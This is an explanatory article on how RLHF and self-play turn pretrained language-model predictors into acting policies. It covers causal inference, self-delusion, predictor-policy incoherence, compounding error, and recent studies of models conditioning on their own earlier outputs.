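# How RLHF and self-play turn pretrained predictors into acting policies

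## Predictors, policies and causes

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. In pretraining, the network learns to predict how existing documents continue, and the result is called a pretrained predictor, or base model. Further training turns the predictor into a system that answers questions, writes programs and operates software. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model to produce responses that score highly on a reward learned from human judgements. Another, self-play, trains the model on interactions in which copies or earlier versions of it fill the other roles. Both methods train the model on its own outputs, making the outputs that lead to good results more likely. Researchers disagree about whether either method rests on a sound theory of cause and effect, and following the disagreement requires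 some terms from statistics, reinforcement learning and the study of causation.

### What a predictor learns

Text reaches the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position in a document, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss at that position is the log-loss, −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. Training lowers the average loss over a very large body of text. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text.

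Log-loss favours accurate probabilities over bold ones. Suppose that after a certain sentence half of all writers continue with "tea" and half with "coffee". A model that splits its probability evenly pays 0.69 on average. A model that puts 90% on "tea" pays 1.20, because its small penalties on "tea" do not make up for the heavy ones on "coffee". No assignment beats the even split. The excess of 0.51 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data and the model, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

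D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P gives the frequency of each outcome in the data, and Q gives the probability the model assigns to it. The divergence is zero only when P and Q are equal, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero for an outcome that occurs in the data.

A perfectly trained predictor would give the true probability distribution of what comes next in every context. Earlier words carry information about the writer and the subject, and a good predictor's probabilities shift accordingly. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) point out in the DeepMind report *Shaking the foundations* that when hidden variables govern a sequence, predicting it this way amounts to Bayesian inference about those variables.

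Still, the predictor has only a distribution over text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base model Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, goes on to the governor of Florida, and then drifts into calendar entries and fragments of search pages, since web pages often run on that way. Tülu 3 405B, a model with post-training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. The base model also had the fact, but its training had not favored the short answer.

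### From predicting to acting

A predictor starts to act as soon as somebody samples from it. Software draws one token from the model's distribution, appends it to the context, computes the next distribution, and repeats. The network doesn't change, but its output now has effects, such as when a person reads a sampled sentence or a computer runs a sampled command. Each sampled token also becomes part of the context for later ones, whereas in pretraining that context was written by human authors.

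A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy and a predictor can be the same table of probabilities, but a policy is judged by the consequences of its actions and a predictor by the accuracy of its predictions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves and can also play by making whatever move it predicts. Suppose that in some position the grandmaster chooses a safe exchange 70% of the time and a sharper, better move 30% of the time. The perfect predictor gives the exchange a probability of 70%, because any other figure would increase its expected log-loss. The best policy plays the sharper move every time.

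Chess is also a favorable case because the board shows everything the grandmaster could see. Ortega and colleagues note that copying an expert's predicted actions works under special assumptions, such as that the record contains everything the expert's choice depended on and that the expert's way of choosing stays fixed. Douglas and colleagues conclude that in most settings, learning to predict a capable expert does not produce a comparably capable agent, and that more data of the same kind does not close the gap. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) traces the problem to the training signal, because next-token pretraining directly supervises how text continues but not what state of the world follows an action.

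Reinforcement learning supplies a signal of that sort. The signal is the reward, a number that measures how well things went, and the aim is a policy with the highest expected reward. Lambert uses a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. It begins by switching the heater on and off at random and gradually settles on a sensible rule: on when the room is below 70, off otherwise. Let the reward be 1 for each minute that the room is within a degree of the target. A run of 68°, heater on, 69°, heater on, 70°, heater off, then earns 2. A run of this kind, a sequence of situations and actions, is a trajectory. Its probability is a product of two sorts of factor:

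p(trajectory) = p(s₀) · ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Training can change the π factors, which are the policy's choices, but not the remaining factors, which describe how the room starts out and how it responds to the heater. A pretrained predictor multiplies next-token probabilities across the whole sequence without making this distinction, regardless of who wrote each token.

Under standard RLHF, a language model's trajectory is very short. The prompt is the situation, the whole response is a single action, and the reward comes from a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score outputs. Lambert stresses that the response does not determine the next prompt, so nothing corresponds to a room warming up after its thermostat turns on the heat.

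Because the starting point is a capable predictor, developers usually add a KL penalty, a training cost for moving the model's output distribution away from that of a reference model. The policy then maximises

average reward − β · D(policy ‖ reference)

where β sets the price of moving. Return to "tea" and "coffee", with a reference model that splits evenly, a reward of 1 for "tea" and 0 for "coffee", and β equal to 1. Without the penalty the best policy says "tea" every time. With it, the best policy says "tea" about 73% of the time; beyond that point each further gain in reward costs more in divergence than it brings in. The penalty keeps the policy partly a predictor.

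### Correlation and intervention

A learner can use reward to see which actions were followed by good outcomes, but it needs a further step to conclude that the actions caused them. The standard example is that people who see a doctor are more often ill than people who don't, even though staying away doesn't make anyone healthier.

In a group of 100 people, 10 are ill. Eight of the ill see a doctor, and so do nine of the 90 who are well. Of the 17 visitors, 47% are ill, compared with about 2% of the 83 who stay at home. If all 100 were sent to the doctor, 10% of the visitors would be ill, the same as in the population. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where x happened. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when somebody sets x from outside, so that x carries no information about its usual causes. In the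 notation of Schulte and Poupart's *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024), P(Illness | Visit) far exceeds P(Illness | do(Visit)), which equals P(Illness).

In this example the arrow of causation runs backwards, from the outcome to the action. Time order rules that out when the outcome comes later, but it leaves another trap open. Suppose the outcome of interest is absence from work the following week, that only the ill are absent, and that the visit itself makes no difference. Illness now causes both the visit and the absence. If the records omit it, illness is a confounder: an unobserved cause of both an action and its outcome, which makes their correlation misleading about the action's effect. Write z for the confounder. The two quantities are

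P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z)

and they differ only in the last factor. Observation weights the cases by how common illness is among visitors, which gives 47%. Intervention weights them by how common it is in general, which gives 10%. The do-operator cuts the link from the causes of an action to the action and leaves every other link in place. Computing its result from records therefore requires a view of which causes there are.

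The two quantities agree when the learner has enough information. If the records had included illness, comparing ill visitors with ill people who stayed at home would have shown no difference. According to *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), an ordinary predictive model can learn the right effects from logged interactions if its inputs include the action and the complete state of the environment, no hidden factor influences both the action and what follows, and there is enough data on the relevant actions. Agents built from several language-model modules may well fail to meet these conditions. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) shows that in such agents, hidden factors can influence both the choice of an action and its result, and that accuracy on the logged data cannot by itself remove the resulting error.

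So it matters whether the data come from the policy being trained (on-policy data) or from a fixed record, often of someone else's behaviour (offline data). In Schulte and Poupart's example, an injured athlete shoots less often and scores less often when shooting. The athlete, learning from experience, knows about the injury and can allow for it. A coach who has only a table of shots and goals cannot, and will misjudge what shooting achieves. Offline data are harmless when nothing is hidden from the learner. The first phase of training for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used records of masters' games, and the learner could see everything on the board that influenced the masters' moves.

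Language-model training involves the same choice. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, takes only the prompts from a public preference dataset, has the model write its own responses, and scores those with a reward model. Its developers chose this over fitting the model to the dataset's fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

### The order of training

Developers of current models combine these kinds of learning in a rough sequence. They start with pretraining, then do instruction tuning, which is supervised training on requests paired with good responses. Then come RLHF and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a program such as a unit test scores the result. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, Verma (2026) says that form comes from instruction tuning, taste from a learned judge and judgement from a program. Some developers add self-play,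 with copies of the model as opponents or partners. The sequence varies. For example, according to Lambert, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek ran large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems for its R1 model before it mixed in preference rewards. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes one reinforcement-learning stage that uses reward models, automatic verifiers and task success together. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems usually go through the pipeline more than once because developers keep revising the preference data and the reward models.

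### The missing causal account

No step in this sequence requires an explicit causal model, which has led to the criticism that the methods lack a principled account of causes. Ortega and colleagues, writing before the present generation of systems, reported a widespread view that sequence models do not understand the effects of their own actions. They traced the problem to how the models are used. A model trained on an expert's recorded behaviour predicts that behaviour correctly, but it goes wrong when it has to act and then conditions on its own actions as if they were observations. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) repeats the warning for language models that use tools, whose outputs return to them as inputs. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) object that post-training typically uses the predictor only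 as a starting point for the policy and then reinforces whatever worked in the past, whereas an agent among other learning agents needs to predict a changing future.

The methods could work well even if both complaints are right, and there is a serious reply to the complaints. Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent learning online needs no separate causal model to estimate the effects of its actions, because it is aware of the causes of its own choices and no hidden factor can confound them with the rewards. Douglas and colleagues prove, for simple decision problems, that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes the errors that come from imitation. If these results carry over to language models, the causal account may be implicit in the training procedure. Judging whether it is requires asking what such an account would settle, and three questions stand out.

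Ortega argues that a model's own action is a choice, and that only the world's response to it can support one hypothesis over another. A model that breaks this rule falls into self-delusion, the error of treating its own action as evidence about hidden facts. Meulemans and colleagues allow an exception. If two copies of one model face the same decision, one copy's choice is good evidence of what the other will do, although it does not cause the other's choice. The copies' shared origin is a common cause of both choices, as illness is a common cause in the doctor example. They disagree with Ortega about whether a rational agent should cut the link between its choice and that common cause, as the do-operator does, or use it.

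A person who compares two pieces of medical advice reports which one reads better, not what happened to patients who followed it. On-policy training can establish which responses cause the reward model's score to rise, but whether those responses also cause better outcomes for patients depends on how the raters arrived at their judgements. A unit test comes closer to measuring the outcome that matters, because it runs the program.

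In the trajectory formula, the designer decides what counts as the policy's choices and what counts as the world's responses. Standard RLHF leaves the user's next message out of the problem entirely. Training over many turns includes that message as something the model's reply can influence, and training against other learners includes their future behaviour as well. What the trained network treats as under its control may differ from what the designer specified. One can test this by changing how strongly an action affects something, such as a user's mood or the model's own later steps, and seeing whether the probability of the action changes.

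## Where a predictor fails when it is made to act

A predictor can forecast other people perfectly and still act badly. It may treat a move it sampled itself as evidence about facts it has never seen, an error called self-delusion. It may also choose an opening move as if an average player were going to finish the game. Compounding error instead starts with an inaccurate prediction. A small mistake leads to situations the training data do not cover, where further mistakes are more likely.

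### A choice mistaken for evidence

Ortega and colleagues explain self-delusion with a game called prize-or-frog. One of two closed boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Over many rounds, somebody records which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

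A predictor trained on this record learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. Both statements are true of the expert, so a spectator who sees the expert reach for box 1 can infer that the prize is there.

Now the predictor has to play. Nobody tells it where the prize is, so it draws a box from its 50–50 distribution, say box 1. The draw enters the context in the place where the expert's choice would have stood, and the predictor computes what follows. Write θ for the box with the prize and a for the box opened. Conditioning on the choice gives

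P(prize | a = 1) = Σ P(prize | θ, a = 1) · P(θ | a = 1) = 1 · 1 + 0 · 0 = 1

where the first product covers a prize in box 1 and the second a prize in box 2. Setting the choice from outside gives

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a = 1) · P(θ) = 1 · ½ + 0 · ½ = ½

The error is in the factor P(θ | a = 1). The expert opens box 1 only when θ is 1. But the predictor draws its box independently of θ, so the odds that the box holds the prize are still even after the draw. If the predictor had drawn box 2, it would have forecast a prize there with equal certainty. The hidden location is a confounder, like illness in the doctor example, and the two calculations would agree if the predictor could see it.

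The table of probabilities is not enough to decide whether to condition on the action or intervene on it. Suppose a conjurer slips the prize into whichever box the player opens. The record would look the same, with each box opened half the time and a prize in it every time. But opening box 1 would now cause the prize to be there, so a forecast of probability 1 would be right. Ortega and colleagues show formally that intervening and conditioning give the same answer if the action comes before the hidden variable in the causal order.

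The delusion does no harm in a single round, since a player without information wins half the time whatever it forecasts. It does harm when later choices depend on the false belief. To show this, Ortega and colleagues built a model of an expert playing a five-armed bandit, a row of five slot machines with unknown odds. One arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25, and each arm is equally likely to be the good one. The expert knows which arm is good and pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A player that does not know which arm is good samples its moves from the model for twenty rounds.

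Calculating the odds for a single pull shows what goes wrong. Before the pull, each arm has a 20% chance of being the best. Afterwards, the chance that the pulled arm is the best is as follows.

| Result of the pull | Conditioning on the pull | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| The arm paid | 82% | 43% |
| The arm paid nothing | 33% | 8% |

A pull that pays nothing should lower the probability that the arm is the best one, and under intervention it does, from 20% to 8%. Under conditioning, the probability rises to 33%, because the expert is six times as likely to pull the best arm as any given other arm. The pull therefore multiplies the odds that the arm is best by six, while the failure to pay only divides them by three, so each losing pull doubles the odds. A player that settles on a bad arm early can become more confident in it with each loss.

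The sampled runs fit this. Ortega and colleagues print three runs under each treatment, with arm 1 as the best arm. Under conditioning, one run pulled arm 3 in nineteen of the twenty rounds and collected five rewards. Another pulled arm 2 fourteen times and the best arm once. The third happened to try arm 1 early and stuck to it. Under intervention, all three runs moved around at first, then pulled the best arm nine, eight and eight times in their last ten rounds. Six runs only illustrate the difference, but the pattern follows from the odds above. Intervening produces Thompson sampling, a known and well-behaved policy that draws a hypothesis about the best arm in proportion to its current probability, then acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true.

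### The same error in text

A language model's actions and observations are both tokens. The hidden variable is whatever the writers of the training text knew but did not write down, such as their intentions or the menu in front of them. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that tells a customer the dish is cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that it is tacos, and says cheeseburgers again the next time the customer asks.

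Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose half of all restaurants serve cheeseburgers and half serve tacos. Staff name the right dish 95% of the time, and customers who name a dish are right 80% of the time. The model, which has no information about this restaurant, samples "cheeseburgers", and the customer objects that it serves tacos. If the model treats its own answer as evidence, the weights are 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.2 for cheeseburgers and 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.8 for tacos, so the probability of cheeseburgers is 83%. The model's guess then outweighs the customer's objection, even though only the objection carries information about the restaurant. If the model treats its answer as an intervention, the 0.95 and the 0.05 drop out, and the probability of tacos is 80%.

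In the general form, a person writes the first word, the model the second and the person the third. To predict the third word, the model must infer the writer's hidden state from the earlier words, but the second word is evidence about that state only if a person wrote it. If the transcript doesn't show who wrote each word, a predictor has no reason to leave the second word out. Ortega and colleagues add that if such output ends up in a later training corpus, learning from that corpus confirms the model's own biases.

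Douglas and colleagues give an everyday example. Someone asks a model who wrote a research paper, and the model, which is uncertain, samples "Maxwell". The context now contains a statement that Maxwell is the author, which would normally come from someone who has seen the title page, and the model elaborates on it.

They also produced the error in a small trained network. In their padlock game, a player flips fifteen switches, one per turn, to match a secret code. Ten digits of the code are the same in every game and five are random. The training games come from experts who know the whole code, so they never have to try again after setting the last switches. A small transformer trained on these games could not know the five random digits, but it could learn that a lock opens once somebody has set them. Douglas and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 1.39 between the network's forecast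 of an open lock and what actually followed, and the network found the right code in only about 16% of games. The game is artificial, and the researchers designed it to bring out the error, but it shows that an ordinary transformer trained in the ordinary way acquires the error when the theory predicts it will.

### Playing as if someone else will finish the game

Predictor-policy incoherence arises when the training data come from players of mixed skill and someone asks the predictor for the moves that lead to a win, even if no facts about the world are hidden. A designer can do this by putting a success marker at the start of every winning record, training on all the records, and then generating with the marker in place. Prompting a language model to continue the work of an excellent programmer follows the same idea.

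Douglas and colleagues isolate the problem in a card game with three rounds. In each round the player lays a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, so laying them is the best strategy. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins with probability ½, and any other sequence loses.

Let the training data come from 800 players who choose at random, 100 for each of the eight possible sequences. Of the 400 who open with a diamond, only the 100 who go on to lay two more win. Of the 400 who open with a heart, 200 win. There are 300 winners, and 100 of them opened with a diamond. So

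P(diamond first | win) = 1/3 and P(heart first | win) = 2/3

The predictor reproduces these frequencies exactly, so the agent it simulates opens with a heart two times in three, even though it would always win after opening with a diamond. Everyone who opened with a diamond and won then laid two more, so the predictor, still conditioned on winning, gives the second and third diamonds probability 1. The agent's opening probabilities reflect how random players continue, but its own later moves are much better than theirs. It wins two games in three, because it wins every game it opens with a diamond and half of the rest. Random players win three in eight, and the best strategy wins them all.

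The confounder is the identity of the player. In the data, the players who open with a diamond mostly go on to play badly and lose, so the predictor is right to treat a diamond as a sign of a coming loss. That inference fails when the predictor itself plays the diamond, because the predictor will then play the rest of the game. Douglas and colleagues define the incoherence of a policy as the sum, over all situations, of the KL divergence between the policy conditioned on success and the policy itself. It is zero when conditioning on success doesn't change the policy.

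The loss grows with the number of good moves a plan requires. In a ten-card version of the game, only one random player in 1,024 lays ten diamonds, while one in four opens with a heart and wins. The simulated agent would then open with a diamond only once in 257 games, though it would play the other nine cards perfectly after doing so. Such an agent avoids long plans that it could carry out, because it is as cautious as the average author of its data should be.

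Douglas and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.7 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, then had it move first against an opponent who played at random. With a win worth 1 and a draw ½, the model averaged 0.57 without conditioning and 0.71 when conditioned on victory. A perfect player beats a random opponent nearly every time. Some of the shortfall may come from imperfect training rather than incoherence. The experiment does not separate the two, so the three-card arithmetic remains the better argument.

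### Small mistakes that lead off the map

Compounding error is the oldest of these worries. Robotics researchers encountered it when they trained controllers by behaviour cloning, which means learning from recordings to predict what an expert would do in each situation. If a cloned driver drifts slightly towards the edge of the road, it sees a view that the expert, who kept to the middle, never saw. It has had little training on what to do there, so it is more likely to drift further.

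Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on the damage. Let the expert complete a task of T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let the learner disagree with the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. Then

cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

An informal sum in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows where the square comes from. Assume the worst, that after one mistake the learner never finds its way back and loses every remaining step. It errs on the first step with probability ε and loses T steps. It gets through the first and errs on the second with probability ε(1 − ε) and loses T − 1, and so on:

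Tε + (T − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(T−1)

With ε at 1%, this comes to 0.53 lost steps in a ten-step task and 1.97 in a twenty-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. In a hundred-step task the learner loses 37 steps, compared with one if each mistake affected only one step.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports problems in which this worst case occurs and the extra cost grows with the square of T. The paper's remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in the situations the learner reached, and adds those answers to the training data. The extra cost then grows as uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra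 cost grows only in proportion to T. If the expert cannot recover from a single mistake, u is as large as T and the expert's advice does not help.

More recent theory gives a much milder bound for the kind of training that language models receive. Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), studied behaviour cloning with the log-loss, which is the same as next-token prediction. They assume that the model class contains an exact match for the expert and that the model applies the same rule at every step. If the expert is also deterministic and the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R, the learner falls short of the expert by at most 4R times a squared distance between their distributions over complete runs. With n recorded runs, this squared distance shrinks roughly as 1/n, regardless of T. The log-loss over a whole sequence controls the chance of any departure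 from the expert during the run, whereas the older analysis controlled the chance of a mistake at each step and then added up the consequences. If every step carries its own reward, R equals T, so the shortfall grows in proportion to T instead of T².

Foster and colleagues found that the shortfall did not grow with run length for a simulated walking robot (50 to 500 steps) or an Atari game (50 to 300 steps). Their simplified language-generation tests mostly showed the same pattern, but less consistently.

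Guarantees that a next-token predictor's error will not grow with sequence length depend heavily on the assumption that the model class contains the target distribution. A network of limited size probably cannot represent the distribution of all text on the internet exactly, and a small model trained to copy a large one may not be able to match it exactly either. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show that when the assumption fails, the error depends on the sequence length T again. The best model in the class may lie at a small squared distance η² from the target, while next-token prediction selects one whose squared distance grows as η²T until it reaches a ceiling. They prove that any training objective that adds up losses token by token suffers a factor proportional to T. Another estimator avoids the factor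 in principle, but nobody has a practical way to compute it. For a simplified class of models, they also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can bring the factor close to a constant.

How fast errors grow also depends on whether actions are discrete or continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous, such as the torque on a joint, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look benign and with simple experts. With discrete actions, such as the tokens a text model outputs, the growth is at most polynomial.

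### Why scale does not cure a correct prediction

Compounding error shrinks as the predictor improves, and halving ε halves the bound. A larger network also makes it more plausible that the model class contains the target, and a broader corpus covers more of the situations that an error can lead to.

More training data does not fix self-delusion or incoherence, because neither involves a prediction error. In prize-or-frog, the predictor assigns probability 1 to a prize after the expert opens a box, and a million more rounds would confirm that figure. In the card game, one third is the true share of winners who opened with a diamond, so a perfectly trained model opens with a diamond exactly one third of the time, while a poorly trained one might by luck do so more often.

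Ortega and colleagues find that the difficulty remains even when a dataset contains every possible sequence of moves, including those in which a player opened the wrong box. Suppose the model picks an action different from the one in the record it is training on. To continue from there, the trainer could look for another record that begins with the model's action. But the expert in that record may have taken the action because the hidden facts were different. Joining the two records would then combine moves made under different hidden facts, and nothing in the records would show this. As the conjurer's version of the box game illustrates, different causal processes can produce identical records. Telling them apart requires an assumption about the hidden variable or another kind of data.

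The hidden variable also makes self-delusion different from the drifting car's problem. Ortega and colleagues note that DAgger's advantage over plain imitation disappears if the learner can predict the expert's actions exactly. A hidden variable biases the learner however expressive the model is and however much data it has, so the learner needs an expert to correct it during its own runs. Their training scheme, counterfactual teaching, depends on such an expert.

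"More data of the same kind" is an important qualification in the case of incoherence, because a different kind of data can help. Suppose one in ten players in the card data is skilled and always lays three diamonds. Among the winners, 49% now open with a diamond, up from a third but still far from the right answer. If the prompt can single out the skilled players, the figure rises to 100%. Douglas and colleagues therefore expect trouble on tasks where nothing in the context can make the model simulate competent agents, and they suggest that incoherence may partly explain why base models need such careful prompting. However, prompting cannot make the model simulate a player better than any in the data. Retraining a model on its own outputs supplies the missing kind of evidence, because those runs show what happens when the model itself makes the move.

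### When the hidden facts come into view

Self-delusion depends on the model not knowing what the experts knew, so it weakens as the context reveals that information. When the other evidence is overwhelming, a wrong inference from the model's own words does little harm. If the customer in the menu example is 99.9% reliable instead of 80%, a model that conditions on its own guess gives tacos a 98% probability, and one that intervenes gives them 99.9%. The gap shrinks from 63 percentage points to about two.

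Ortega and colleagues accept that their argument is limited because, in many domains, an observation is so rich that it practically identifies the task, as a photograph of the road tells a driver most of what matters. They expect a large gap between treating actions as observations and treating them as interventions when observations are ambiguous and the agent cannot gather more. A model with no search tool is in this position when asked about an obscure paper. With a search tool, it can bring the title page into its context as an observation. Tool use reduces how often the distinction matters, but it does not make a model treat its own actions as interventions.

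### Learning to experiment by reading

A stronger objection is that a system trained only on records might learn how to discover hidden facts for itself. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that this can work. They compare it to learning to be a scientist by reading a textbook of past experiments.

In their simplest experiment, the world consists of five variables, A to E, linked by a causal graph that changes each episode. An expert begins each episode without knowing the graph. It sets every variable in turn and observes the effect on the others. Then a cue names one variable to make as large as possible, and the expert works out from what it observed which variable to set. A transformer learned to predict the expert's actions from many such episodes, with no reward and no chance to act.

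The researchers trained the agent only on graphs where D had no influence on E, direct or indirect, although the two might be correlated because something else influenced both. They then had the agent act in graphs where E depended mainly on D. In one version of the test, setting D was the best way to raise E. In another, D lay on the path between E and the best variable to set. The agent could not recall the answer from training, because it had a separate output for each variable and had never seen setting D affect E.

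The agent still obtained close to the best possible reward. To find out how, Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with those of four simpler rules. One rule repeated whichever experiment had produced the highest value of the target, another chose the variable whose setting had changed the target most, and the other two relied on correlations. The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly better than any of these rules did. In a variant with ten variables, where a cue marked five as relevant, the agent also learned to experiment only on the relevant ones, even when it had never seen that combination of variables.

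This result is compatible with Ortega and colleagues' argument. The expert in the five-variable world had no private knowledge, since all its choices depended on the outcomes of its own experiments, which were in the record that the learner read. Nothing hidden influenced both the expert's choice and its result, so conditioning on a past action gives the same prediction as intervening on it. In the corresponding version of prize-or-frog, the expert first looks into one box in plain view. A predictor trained on that expert would learn to look, and would then know where the prize is. A predictor can therefore learn a good deal from passive data that show people finding things out, but is misled by data that show only people who already know. Both kinds of writing are common. A debugging log or a scientific paper often describes how its author found the answer, and an encyclopaedia entry usually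 does not.

Lampinen and colleagues then tested a real language model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, with no training after pretraining. The task, presented as text, involved objects that differ in colour, shape and texture. Only one of these dimensions counts, and the player isn't told which. The player earns a reward by picking the object that is unique in that dimension. In the experimental rounds, the player may first change a feature of an object, then pick it up and see whether the reward comes. In the final round, the player must choose among objects that are each unique in a different dimension. The prompt contained four worked examples that covered two of the dimensions, and the test covered the third.

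The model applied the strategy to the new dimension only when the worked examples included explanations and reasoning. Without them, it had some success on the two familiar dimensions but failed on the new one. The prompt was also strong, because the researchers had selected examples that gave good performance on the familiar dimensions. A purely pretrained model therefore had the ability but needed considerable help to use it. Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that confounding is harmless or that reading is as good as acting. Their graphs are small and contain no loops, and they expect models with some active training to develop more robust strategies.

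### What current language models do with their own words

The bandit and padlock examples don't show how much of this matters in the systems people use. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to that question, though none was designed to test Ortega and colleagues' theory directly.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, a leading model at the time, generate 729 replies in 150 real conversations between people and chatbots. They used another model to flag replies in which something from an earlier answer had wrongly carried over. It flagged 14.3% of the replies, and 39% of the conversations contained at least one flagged reply. In a typical case, a user asks for code that uses one method of plotting data and later asks for a different method. The model writes the new code with a setting that made sense only in the old code.

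Most of these cases are not self-delusion in the strict sense. The most common type, with 39 instances, was keeping the form of an earlier answer after the user had asked for something else. The type closest to the Maxwell example, a false statement that the model later treats as true, occurred in 27 of the 729 replies (3.7%).

To test whether long contexts simply confuse the model, Huang and colleagues took the flagged cases of the three most common types, replaced every earlier answer with unrelated text of the same length, and generated the replies again. All the flagged errors disappeared, so length was not the cause. The test shows less about the mechanism, because replacing the earlier answers also removed the false statements the model could repeat. The model may have mistakenly inferred that somebody must have known what was written, or it may have copied the statements out of habit.

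Deleting the model's own answers also has practical effects. On school mathematics problems that a user reveals piece by piece, models recovered part of their lost accuracy when their earlier replies were deleted from the context. Some had invented a detail in an early reply and built on it. However, *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) points out that users refer back to drafts and decisions that exist only in the model's turns. Its method has a separate analyser reconstruct the task from the user's messages alone, check the model's earlier answers against it, and add a correction to the context or rebuild the context from scratch. One automated judge preferred the resulting replies to those written with the full history and to those written with the model's turns deleted, but the preference depended on which judge was used. Reconstructing the task from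 the user's messages alone is close to what the theory recommends, because the model did not produce them.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a controlled test of self-delusion. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 12B model 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two possible answers, and recorded the probability it gave to the answer it chose. They then asked each question again, with advice supposedly from another model, and let Gemma revise its answer. They showed Gemma its first answer in half the conditions and hid it in the other half.

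The model changed its mind 32.5% of the time when its earlier answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. The cleanest comparison is the condition with blank advice, where the second round offered nothing new. When the answer was hidden, the model's confidence almost perfectly matched an ideal reasoner's. When it was visible, the model never changed its mind, and its confidence was too high by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. An earlier answer may be useful when it sums up a long calculation that is no longer in the context. Here it was a single letter based on a question the model could still read, so it added no information and should not have raised the model's confidence.

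Simple copying does not explain the effect. When Kumaran and colleagues gave the model an easy task and swapped its answer for the wrong one, it corrected the substitute 74.5% of the time. The effect vanished when they left the first answer in view but told the model that the answer came from a different model of similar size. The model then changed its mind in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

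That last finding only partly fits the theory. A predictor that mistakes its own words for those of an informed author should be at least as impressed by an answer from another source, which would in fact be weak evidence. Instead, the model gave weight to an answer labelled as its own and almost none to the same answer under another label. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a drive for self-consistency, like people's tendency to like an option more after choosing it. Self-delusion also predicts that a choice will raise confidence without new information, but the effect may have a different cause. Pretraining text is full of people who stand by what they have said, and training on human preferences may also have shaped how the model handles its own statements and other people's. Gemma 3 had gone through both kinds of training. Kumaran and colleagues propose running the experiment on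 models that have had no RLHF, which would help separate the effects of the two.

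## How RLHF changes a pretrained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began in 2017 as a way to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents, and researchers first applied it to language models in 2019. OpenAI used the version that became standard to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its three stages, each of which produces something the next one needs.

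| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | GPT-3, and answers that people wrote to about 13,000 prompts | A model that imitates those answers |
| Comparisons | People's rankings of sampled answers to about 33,000 prompts | A reward model that scores any answer |
| Reinforcement learning | The imitating model, the reward model, and about 31,000 prompts without labels | A policy |

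Developers have since changed the data, the order and the algorithms, but most current recipes still use the same few pieces of mathematics.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to write the demonstrations and rank the answers. Most prompts were requests that customers had typed into a trial interface. Training on the demonstrations uses the same log-loss as pretraining, so the model is still a predictor, but it now predicts what a contractor would write. If the contractor had information that the model lacks, self-delusion can still occur.

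Even at this stage, training could improve the model's answers while making its predictions worse. After one pass through the demonstrations, the model began to predict held-out demonstrations less well. Ouyang and colleagues still trained it for sixteen passes, because the extra training raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings of its answers.

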